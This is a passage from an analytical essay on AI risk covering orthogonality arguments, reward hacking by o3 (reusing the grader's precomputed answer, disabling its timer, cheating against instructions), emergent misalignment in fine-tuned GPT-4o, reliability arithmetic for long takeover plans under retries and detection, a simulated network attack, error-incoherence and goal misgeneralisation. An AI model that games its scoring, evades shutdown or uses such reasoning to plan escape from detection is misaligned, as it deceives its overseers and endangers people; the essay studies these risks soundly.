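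Häggström considers one way Müller and Cannon could still be right. Perhaps objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and discovering them would compel it to act on them. All three claims are controversial among philosophers. Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral motives, while Hume denied it, and Müller and Cannon themselves treat moral insight without moral motivation as a possibility that needs more argument. Häggström is sceptical that all three claims are true but won't rule it out. If someone gave this a 20% chance and thought it would remove the danger entirely, a conditional risk of 10% would fall to 8%.

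Understanding people might not remove the danger. Bostrom discusses the possibility that morality requires as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine would replace human bodies with matter arranged to feel more pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't advocate it. A machine that shared ordinary human attachments might be safer than one that followed the true morality whatever it required.

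### From possibility to probability

Neither side's philosophical argument establishes how likely a harmful goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend the modest claim that intelligence does not guarantee good motives, then proceed as though they had shown that bad motives are likely. Bostrom's original arguments support only the modest claim. That claim refutes the view that intelligence makes a machine safe, but it is compatible with almost any estimate of risk.

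Developers do not choose a machine's goals at random. They select training material, test the result and reject systems that behave badly. Some writers reach a high probability of catastrophe by instead treating the machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. How well the developers' methods work is an empirical question that definitions of intelligence can't settle.

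### What Russell and Mitchell disagreed about

In *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Alex Flint attributes much of the 2021 debate to a misunderstanding over the word "intelligent". Russell used it for systems that can flexibly steer the future towards a wide variety of goals, while Mitchell used it for something closer to being friendly and helpful. Flint finds both uses reasonable. Someone might hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it was extremely effective at pursuing one short-sighted goal, but happily call a dog intelligent if it responds sensitively to its owner, even though the dog has little effect on the future.

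Flint says the debaters should have dropped the word "intelligence" and asked whether people could build systems that have the power to steer the future but are not friendly, and whether such systems would threaten humanity's existence. Mitchell could then no longer win by saying that the paperclip machine is not truly intelligent, because it would be just as dangerous whatever it was called.

But Flint goes too far in suggesting that they had no real disagreement about powerful machines. In her interview with Harris, Mitchell makes a prediction that does not depend on the word. She would bet that no system could match people across the whole range of human tasks without growing up in a social and cultural world, and she expects systems that do so to acquire ethics along the way. Russell expects engineers to be able to build equally capable systems that lack ethics. The remaining questions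 are whether broad ability requires something like a human upbringing, and whether a system that learns from people comes to share their concern for one another or only to know about it.

Language models provide part of an answer to the first question. They have had no childhood and belong to no community, yet they write software, argue about law and explain people's motives. Mitchell can fairly say that they remain brittle and far less general than humans, but they have come further without an upbringing than her view would have led most people to expect. Their training data also includes an enormous amount of writing by socialised people, which makes them an unusually good test of the second question.

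### A machine that learns what people mean too late

An older reply to the dilemma concerns timing. In 2013 Rob Bensinger answered critics who said that programmers need only tell a machine to do what they mean. One of them, Richard Loosemore, had argued that an AI so confused that it took "maximise human pleasure" to mean putting everyone on a drug drip would never have become powerful. Bensinger agreed that a superintelligent machine would know what the instruction meant, but argued that its makers have to give it a goal while it is still too simple to know. They must specify a rough indicator of what they want, in terms the early machine can use, and the machine then becomes more intelligent while pursuing that indicator. By the time it understands what its makers meant, its goal gives it no reason to adopt their wishes.

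The makers also can't tell the machine to become good once it is clever enough to know what goodness is, because that instruction too needs an indicator of goodness that a simple machine can follow. A slightly wrong indicator would lead the machine to something other than goodness. Bensinger did not think the finished machine could help, because its makers would need its advice before they had built it.

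He was writing about a machine whose goal programmers had written in code. Language models reverse his order. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict human text and so learns a great deal about what people mean. Developers train it to behave as an assistant only afterwards. By then it can make sense of a request to be helpful and avoid harm, so the developers don't have to define helpfulness in code.

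This is progress on Bensinger's problem, and the sceptics deserve some credit for expecting a capable machine to understand what it was told. It does not fully solve the problem, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. If a model can raise its score by doing something nobody wanted, training can teach it to do that, even if it understands what people want.

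### Models that cheat and know it

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported a clear case of this in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy objective in ways its designers did not intend. One task asked OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, to write a faster version of a program. Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. It also disabled a function the software needed to time the program properly.

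METR detected reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30%. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set, it detected 8 cases in 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR thought the rates probably differed because models could see the scoring code in RE-Bench. When METR asked o3 whether a reward-hacking solution matched what the user intended, it answered no all ten times.

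The model could state what the user wanted but did something else, as Russell and Byrnes said could happen. The dilemma excludes such a case because it assumes that a machine acts against people's wishes only when it misunderstands them.

A sceptic could say that o3 misread them while it was working and saw the problem only when METR asked. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their trick questions, where models usually knew that a slotted spoon can't carry water but failed to use the fact. That explanation is less convincing when the prompt forbids the behaviour. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested five models in four scenarios, including a chess game that a model could win by cheating and situations where it might evade a shutdown. o3 hacked by far the most, often when the instructions told it not to. A language model judged the results from a single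 prompt, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with METR's.

The scenarios also suggest that more capable models need not behave worse. Claude Opus 4 was newer and generally more capable than Claude 3.7, and it hacked less. Conduct did not consistently improve or worsen with ability, which fits better with the view that it depends on how each developer trained its model than with the view that ability alone determines it.

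"Caring" here means only that what a system knows about people's wishes affects what it does, which doesn't require it to have feelings about the user. In the hacked runs, that knowledge had too little effect, at least when the model could get a high score by other means.

### Flawed code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe how they unintentionally changed a model's conduct. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning them. They then asked the model a selected set of eight questions unrelated to programming, and it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. Some of these recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

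Training on 6,000 pieces of code very probably did not erase what GPT-4o had learned earlier about human values. It changed what the model did with that knowledge. Someone other than the developer can therefore make a well-behaved system behave much worse with a little further training, while its understanding of people stays roughly the same.

Another part of the experiment is more favourable to Mitchell. When the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model's code was just as flawed, but it no longer gave hostile answers. Its general conduct depended on what supplying the code meant in context. Secretly giving someone dangerous code is a betrayal, and training the model to betray users in that one way led it to betray them in others. This is roughly what we would expect if, as Mitchell claims, values are closely tied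 to one another and to the rest of a mind.

Reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour in the same way. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more willing to deceive people and sabotage work. Telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model kept exploiting the scoring.

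If misconduct generalises, good conduct may too, and developers could then instil a broadly decent character without foreseeing every situation. For the same reason, a small fault in training can affect far more than the task on which it arose. The experiments support Mitchell's view that values are connected, but they count against the further inference that a system that understands people will treat them well, since the values that spread through these models were bad.

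### Human norms learned from human text

The best evidence for her side of the second question is how language models ordinarily behave. In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that older writers on AI risk did not foresee systems that learn by imitating people. A model that learns this way will probably have goals like those of the people it imitates. Salib and Goldstein find that language models seem to have vaguely human goals in conversation and show no sign of pursuing one goal to the exclusion of everything else, and they can hardly imagine one consuming the world to recount paperclips.

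METR's results are consistent with this. o3 was among the models that reward-hacked most often, yet it did so in fewer than one in a hundred of its runs on HCAST. A random draw from all possible goals would not produce an assistant that nearly always tries to do what it was asked. Anyone who expected capable AI to be alien from the start should therefore lower their estimate of the likelihood of harmful goals, at least for systems of this kind.

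Salib and Goldstein doubt that the pattern will last. Reasoning models such as o3 first learn by imitation, but a second stage of training rewards them for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. That stage resembles the training of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go and often plays in ways no person would. The more a model's abilities come from being rewarded for results, the less reason we have to expect its goals to stay human. Tests of reward hacking support this so far. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raises the rate at which models exploit flaws in a task's scoring, though more of that training adds only a little. Precautions at the time of use reduce the exploitation but don't eliminate it.

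They also question whether human values would be enough. People understand one another fairly well and mostly share the same norms, but they still rob each other and fight wars because they compete for scarce resources and cannot be sure what others will do. AI systems with humanlike goals might conflict with humanity for the same reasons. Mitchell relies on upbringing to make an intelligent machine safe, but people with normal upbringings have harmed strangers on a very large scale when they thought their own group would benefit.

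### What remains of the dilemma

According to one half of the dilemma, a machine that misreads people is too stupid to defeat them. There is much truth in this when the machine must deceive and outmanoeuvre many people who are trying to resist, because a system that kept misjudging their reactions would probably give itself away. But the reasoning applies only to a contest between the machine and people. Nobody at Knight was trying to resist the trading software until most of the damage was done, and a person who uses AI to design a weapon can supply whatever understanding of people the plan requires.

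The other half of the argument is that a machine clever enough to defeat people would know what they meant. Language models have made this more believable than it was in 2013. It is now hard to believe that a superintelligence would destroy the world because it misunderstood how many paperclips its owner wanted. This understanding also helps developers, who can write rules in plain language and expect a capable system to grasp their intent. People who feared AI mainly because it might take instructions too literally should therefore be less afraid.

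Better machine understanding of people should not reassure someone who fears a machine that knows what people want and does something else. METR found that combination in o3, a system people were already using, and it did little harm there mainly because the tasks were harmless. Better understanding would not have given o3 its users' goals, and it might have helped o3 cheat in the way they were least likely to notice.

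## Whether unreliable systems can carry out long harmful plans

o3's cheating took a few actions on a single computer. Seizing power would take a long series of actions, and sceptics doubt that anything so error-prone could complete them all.

If a plan has 100 steps and fails when any one of them fails, a system that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of completing it. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A system with 95% reliability may impress people in a demonstration, but it would almost certainly fail at a plan this long.

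The 0.6% figure is calculated for a single attempt in which the system never corrects a mistake and errors at different steps are independent. Real attempts may not meet these conditions.

### Trying again

Software is easy to copy and restart. With 500 independent tries, a plan with a 0.6% chance of success would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The sceptic therefore needs a reason to think the system wouldn't get 500 tries.

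Discovery is a good one, because a failed attempt to rob a bank or bribe an official may alert someone. Suppose each failed try carries a 10% chance that people catch the system and stop it for good. If they don't, it tries again. Where *p* is the chance that one try succeeds and *c* is the chance of capture after a failure, the chance of ever succeeding is:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

For the 0.6% plan this comes to about 6%, even with unlimited tries.

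Detection protects people much better against an unreliable system than against a reliable one. A system that gets 99% of its steps right, and so completes the plan on 37% of its tries, has an 85% chance of succeeding before anyone stops it, compared with 6% for the unreliable system. These chances also depend heavily on how alert people are. If they catch only 1% of failed tries, the unreliable system's chance rises to 37%.

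Stopping a system permanently is harder than catching it once, because people would have to find every copy. Nobody can recall a model whose parameters are already on thousands of private computers.

### Repairing mistakes

A system that notices a failed step can repeat that step instead of the whole plan. If each try succeeds 95% of the time, a second try raises the success rate per step to 99.75%, and the 100-step plan succeeds 78% of the time. This takes about 105 actions, whereas 500 attempts at the whole plan would take roughly 10,000. If the system notices only four in five of its mistakes, the plan still succeeds 30% of the time. If it notices every mistake but has a 10% chance of being caught after each one, the plan succeeds 48% of the time.

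A system can repair a mistake only if the mistake is visible and reversible. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, but an official who sees through a lie may call the police without telling the system.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) compared failed runs by GPT-4 with failed runs by a later model. GPT-4 tended to repeat the action that had failed, while the later model was much better at adapting after a mistake. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information, and both situations would be common in a secret plan against people.

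### Copies that make the same mistakes

Five hundred tries help much less if they all fail at the same point. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports, for example, that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Retries would raise the share of tasks GPT-5 solves to about two thirds, because they help only with the tasks that had mixed results. If it had an independent 50% chance on every try at every task, five tries would solve 97% of them. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that fails a task all six times might still succeed on the hundredth try. But if a plan contains even one step the model can't do, it will fail however many copies attempt it.

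By the same reasoning, a plan made up only of steps the model always gets right would succeed nearly every time. An average success rate per step can therefore overstate or understate a plan's chance of success. Knowing which steps the system does reliably would be useful for planning an attack, whether a person or the system itself does the planning.

### Ord's half-life model

Counting steps is an awkward way to measure a task's length, since the same task can be divided into ten steps or a thousand. METR instead measures how long skilled people need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Both horizons refer to the time people need, and the model itself usually takes much less.

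Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. This is the sceptic's chain argument applied to minutes instead of steps. The probability of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task, because doubling the length squares the probability of success.

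The model also predicts that the horizon for any other success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, where ln is the natural logarithm. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, horizons were doubling every seven months, so he expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. At the faster rate METR has measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, the wait would be a little over two years.

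Ord thought the model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own more complicated curve. He took this as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to be better at it. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so under the model they would succeed about 6% of the time at twelve hours, but their rate there was above 20%. Ord cautioned that the human figures mixed people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

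Newer models fit the prediction worse. METR (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on its original set of tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread (tdo, 2025), gives the figures from METR's report on GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
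| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The 289-minute figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 110 to 1,268 minutes. At the low end, the prediction would be 35 minutes, not far from what METR measured. But the predictions are too high for all three models, and in its original paper METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts that they would be about three times shorter.

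Claude Opus 4.5 was much less reliable on half-hour tasks than its headline figure suggests, which may support the sceptic's case, but the same result implies a higher chance of success on long tasks. On METR's curve, success falls more gradually as tasks get longer than it does in Ord's model (METR 2026). A METR curve through 27 and 289 minutes gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 21% chance on a task ten times its 50% horizon, or about 48 hours of human work, compared with 0.1% in Ord's model.

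The 99% horizon is about four minutes in Ord's model and seven seconds on the METR curve. All four figures are estimates rather than measurements, and METR had few tasks close to 48 hours long. Still, they show that compounding a constant failure rate can make an AI model look too reliable on short tasks and far too unreliable on long ones.

### Why success falls more slowly on long tasks

Ord changed his mind in 2026 and now thinks an agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next minute, declines as a task goes on. If so, an agent that got through the early stages of a plan would become increasingly likely to finish it.

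Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that METR's success curves can't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, because tasks also differ in difficulty. An agent could have a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. Its average success would be 75% on one-hour tasks and 47% on ten-hour tasks, whereas a single constant hazard that fit the one-hour result would predict about 5% on the ten-hour tasks. The agent's hazard is constant within every task, but it appears to fall over time because almost all the ten-hour successes come from the half of tasks the agent is better at.

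Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao cites an estimate that a model's runs at one of METR's tasks either all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao's analysis counts against a declining average hazard. But the analysis relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and with METR's newer tasks the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

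If differences between tasks explain most of the pattern, the length of a harmful plan matters less than the tasks it involves. A model might be able to carry out a software attack that would take a person weeks, yet fail every time at a short plan that depends on winning over a suspicious official.

### Time horizons in 2026

Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on METR's newer, larger set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. She warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

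In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from the chart as four hours, which would be almost nine times Opus 4.5's 27 minutes.

These figures are uncertain partly because METR has so few long tasks. The newer set has 31 that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published in late November, found that systematic errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement is better established than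 the horizons themselves.

Equal proportional increases in time horizon may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

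METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions, answers a computer can score, and nobody trying to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on the company's own researchers, describes messier conditions. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success again declines more slowly with task length than in Ord's model, where a 46% success rate would fall to about 21% when the length doubles.

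OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run its models. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Naam's results differ from METR's partly because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it can be much faster.

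METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports continued exponential improvement on some capabilities. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This gives the sceptics some support, because no computer can check in advance whether a plan to deceive a government is a good one.

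### A simulated attack with 32 steps

Breaking into a network is closer to a harmful plan than most of METR's tasks are. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

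If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing all 32 would mean a success rate of about 96% per step. At that rate, a 100-step plan would succeed only about 2% of the time. But an attacker who could make ten independent attempts at the 32-step attack would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

The model could retry freely in the test, because the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. If defenders instead had a 50% chance of permanently stopping the attacker after each failed attempt, its chance of success would be 46%, by the formula for detection. Good defenders would make a large difference, but a 96% success rate per step is already high enough to make an attack of this length a serious threat.

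### Consistency from one run to the next

The most detailed work on agents' reliability comes from a Princeton team that includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to spread slowly. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks in which the models could change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers ran every task five times, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail.

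Over those two years accuracy rose quickly, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any on the assistant tasks. Agents that solved a task once often failed it on another run. They usually coped with broken tools, but some did worse after a harmless change of wording. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

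This conflicts less with METR's finding that most sets of runs agree than it may seem to. On Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure, a task scores 1 if all runs agree, 0 if half of them succeed, and only 0.36 if four out of five succeed. A few tasks with mixed results can therefore lower the average sharply.

They also asked the agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their real success rate than older models' was. On the assistant tasks, however, recent models were not noticeably better at telling which of their attempts had failed, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that can't tell when a step has failed will not go back and repair it, which matters a great deal in a long plan. Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

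This evidence supports the sceptics' claim that agents in 2026 would struggle with a long plan that left little room for error, but it gives less reason to think that people are safe from them. Rabanser and colleagues compare agents with aircraft, for which the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may be a useful assistant, but they argue it would be unacceptable without a person checking its work.

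### When one failure is enough

An unreliable system may fail at a long plan, which needs many successes, and still cause an accident through a single failure. Suppose AI systems make a million decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an error that could cause a disaster. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. Software can reach a million decisions quickly, as when Knight Capital's software made over four million trades in 45 minutes.

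The same error rates have very different consequences for a plan and for a large number of separate decisions:

| Error rate per step or decision | Chance that a 100-step plan succeeds | Chance of at least one error in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.6% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | almost 100% | 0.1% |

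Unreliability makes a system less likely to carry out a long plan to take power but more likely to cause an accident. As systems improve, unreliability could stop protecting against deliberate plans long before accidents become rare. A system that errs once in 1,000 steps would probably complete such a plan, but it would still be far too unreliable to make a million critical decisions.

The 63% is the chance of an error, not of a catastrophe. If an independent check caught 99% of errors, the chance that one got through would fall to about 1%. A check by a model that tends to miss the same errors would help much less. People can also choose how many critical decisions to hand over, but a good record encourages them to hand over more, as with the bank's loan program.

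Shared faults also change the accident calculation. Suppose the average error rate is still one in a million, but errors come in batches of 1,000 because every copy misjudges the same unusual situation. The chance of any error among the million decisions falls from 63% to about 0.1%. But when an error does occur, a thousand systems fail together, and institutions that could have coped with one failure may not cope with a thousand at once.

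Very low error rates are also hard to verify before people rely on a system. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in a million decisions, testers would need about three million error-free trials under conditions like those of real use. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

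## Whether AI failures come from confusion or from pursuing the wrong goal

An error rate measures how often a system fails, but not whether its failures have anything in common. Suppose a payments program sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account. If the wrong account is different each time, the company has scattered errors to correct, but if it is always the same, one account holder accumulates all the misdirected money.

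Random errors can cause accidents but seldom add up to a takeover, because each one is as likely to undo the last as to build on it. But if a system consistently pursues the wrong goal, its actions can build on one another until it has a great deal of money or power. The risk of a takeover therefore depends partly on whether capable systems fail because they are confused or because they pursue the wrong goal.

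The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued in a blog post that people who fear a misaligned superintelligence assume it would be "supercoherent", meaning it would pursue a single goal narrowly and consistently. He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are a "hot mess" whose behaviour is often self-defeating and whose aims change over time, so smarter machines might be incoherent too.

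### Splitting an error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this idea with Sohl-Dickstein, mostly through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave a model the same task many times and compared the results. Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual results scatter around their average. For a task with a numerical answer, the two add up to the average squared error:

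average squared error = bias² + variance

The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its results vary but are right on average.

Suppose a hospital needs 100 vials of a drug and lets a model place the order. Here are three invented models, each run twice:

| Model | Vials ordered | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Error-incoherence |
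|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70, 90 | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% |
| New | 93, 103 | 4 | 25 | 29 | 86% |
| Stubborn | 80, 80 | 400 | 0 | 400 | 0% |

The new model is better than the old one in every way that matters to the hospital. Its average order is nearly right, and its orders vary less. But its error-incoherence is much higher because its bias shrank faster than its variance.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the split based on the probability a model assigns to each answer. For programming tasks, they recorded which tests the model's code passed. They normally took at least 30 samples per question.

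### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of downloadable models. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions meant to reveal dangerous attitudes. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

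Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning in every setting where Hägele and colleagues could measure it. Question difficulty might explain this, since models reason longer about harder questions, so they also compared longer and shorter samples of reasoning for the same question. The longer samples were markedly more incoherent, although their accuracy was about the same. The same was true of software repairs in which the model took more actions. Differences between questions therefore can't be the whole explanation, but a model might also reason longer on a particular run because it has already become confused.

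The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of questions. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. In a survey, one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

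Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. If the hospital averaged four independent orders from the new model, the variance would fall from 25 to about 6, while bias² would stay at 4. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't help after an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an important exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake. Every task in the study had a known right answer, so the researchers believe their targets matched what they wanted. Where developers reward the wrong thing, the researchers worry that bias, meaning consistent error, will come to dominate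 as models improve. The result therefore offers no reassurance about reward hacking, and they call for more research on it.

### Disputes over the measure

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected to the paper and even more to its blog post, which gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry. His main complaint was about the word "incoherence". A model with variance 0.001 and bias 0.000001 would be almost perfectly incoherent by the paper's definition but would hardly ever make a mistake. He saw no reason to expect such a model to be bad at pursuing a goal that people did not share.

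He also thought the paper overstated the effect of model size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, incoherence on general-knowledge questions fell as the models grew in four of five groups, and rose slightly only in the hardest. A commenter questioned whether coherence in the survey's sense has much to do with danger, since a nematode worm may well be more coherent than a human but is much less dangerous to orcas.

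In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, members of the paper's team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". On size, they replied that two of the three kinds of experiment showed a clear increase in incoherence. Those two were the survey and the small models trained to imitate an optimiser, so the evidence from ordinary language models remains mixed. They considered the link between incoherence and task length extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments still do not settle the paper's conclusion.

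Hägele and colleagues also argue that very few possible systems would consistently pursue a fixed goal, so nobody should expect AI to do so without considerable effort. RobertM answered that very few would produce grammatical English either, yet training produces systems that do, and that AI companies are making a considerable effort to build systems that can work reliably towards long-term goals. Hägele's team accepted the comparison but replied that companies are trying to reduce total error, which leaves open whether the remaining errors will be mostly bias or mostly variance.

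RobertM objected that the paper's assumptions rule out a deceptive system, one that behaves well until it has a chance to pursue its own goals. The team replied that such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody asked for. But a test can detect that bias only if it gives the system a chance to produce that outcome. A deceptive system that answered every science question correctly would show no bias on those questions.

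The consistency of a model's errors also doesn't establish whether it was pursuing a goal. The models that recommended walking to the car wash made a consistent error, but not in pursuit of a goal. A model can also do the wrong thing deliberately on only some of its runs. Suppose it behaves badly with probability *p* and properly otherwise, and we score bad behavior as 1 and proper behavior as 0. The average squared error is *p*, bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, which is variance divided by average squared error, is then 1 − *p*. A model that cheats on purpose in 30% of its runs, about the rate METR found for o3 on one set of tasks, would be 70% incoherent. High variance is therefore weak evidence that a model is confused, and it does not rule out a harmful goal on the runs that go wrong.

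### The agent that ran past the coin

A system can acquire a wrong goal even when its developers reward the right thing. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its developers did not intend. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the far right, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

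In CoinRun, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward in every training level, so no one could tell from the agent's score which of the two it had learned. Hägele and colleagues expect the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. But that gap was already small during CoinRun training. The agent went wrong only when the setting changed, and a more capable agent would have reached the wrong place faster.

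More varied training helps. The agent ignored the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in even a small share of the training levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, argued that a small share can still fail because ordinary training maximises the average reward, and rare levels in which two goals conflict barely affect that average. They proposed concentrating training on the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They proved that a system trained almost perfectly by this standard could not misgeneralise in the way they defined, while one trained almost perfectly on the average could. In simple grid worlds, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but did not always work. They also need a simulator that can produce levels where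 the goals conflict, which is much easier to build for a maze than for a company or a government.

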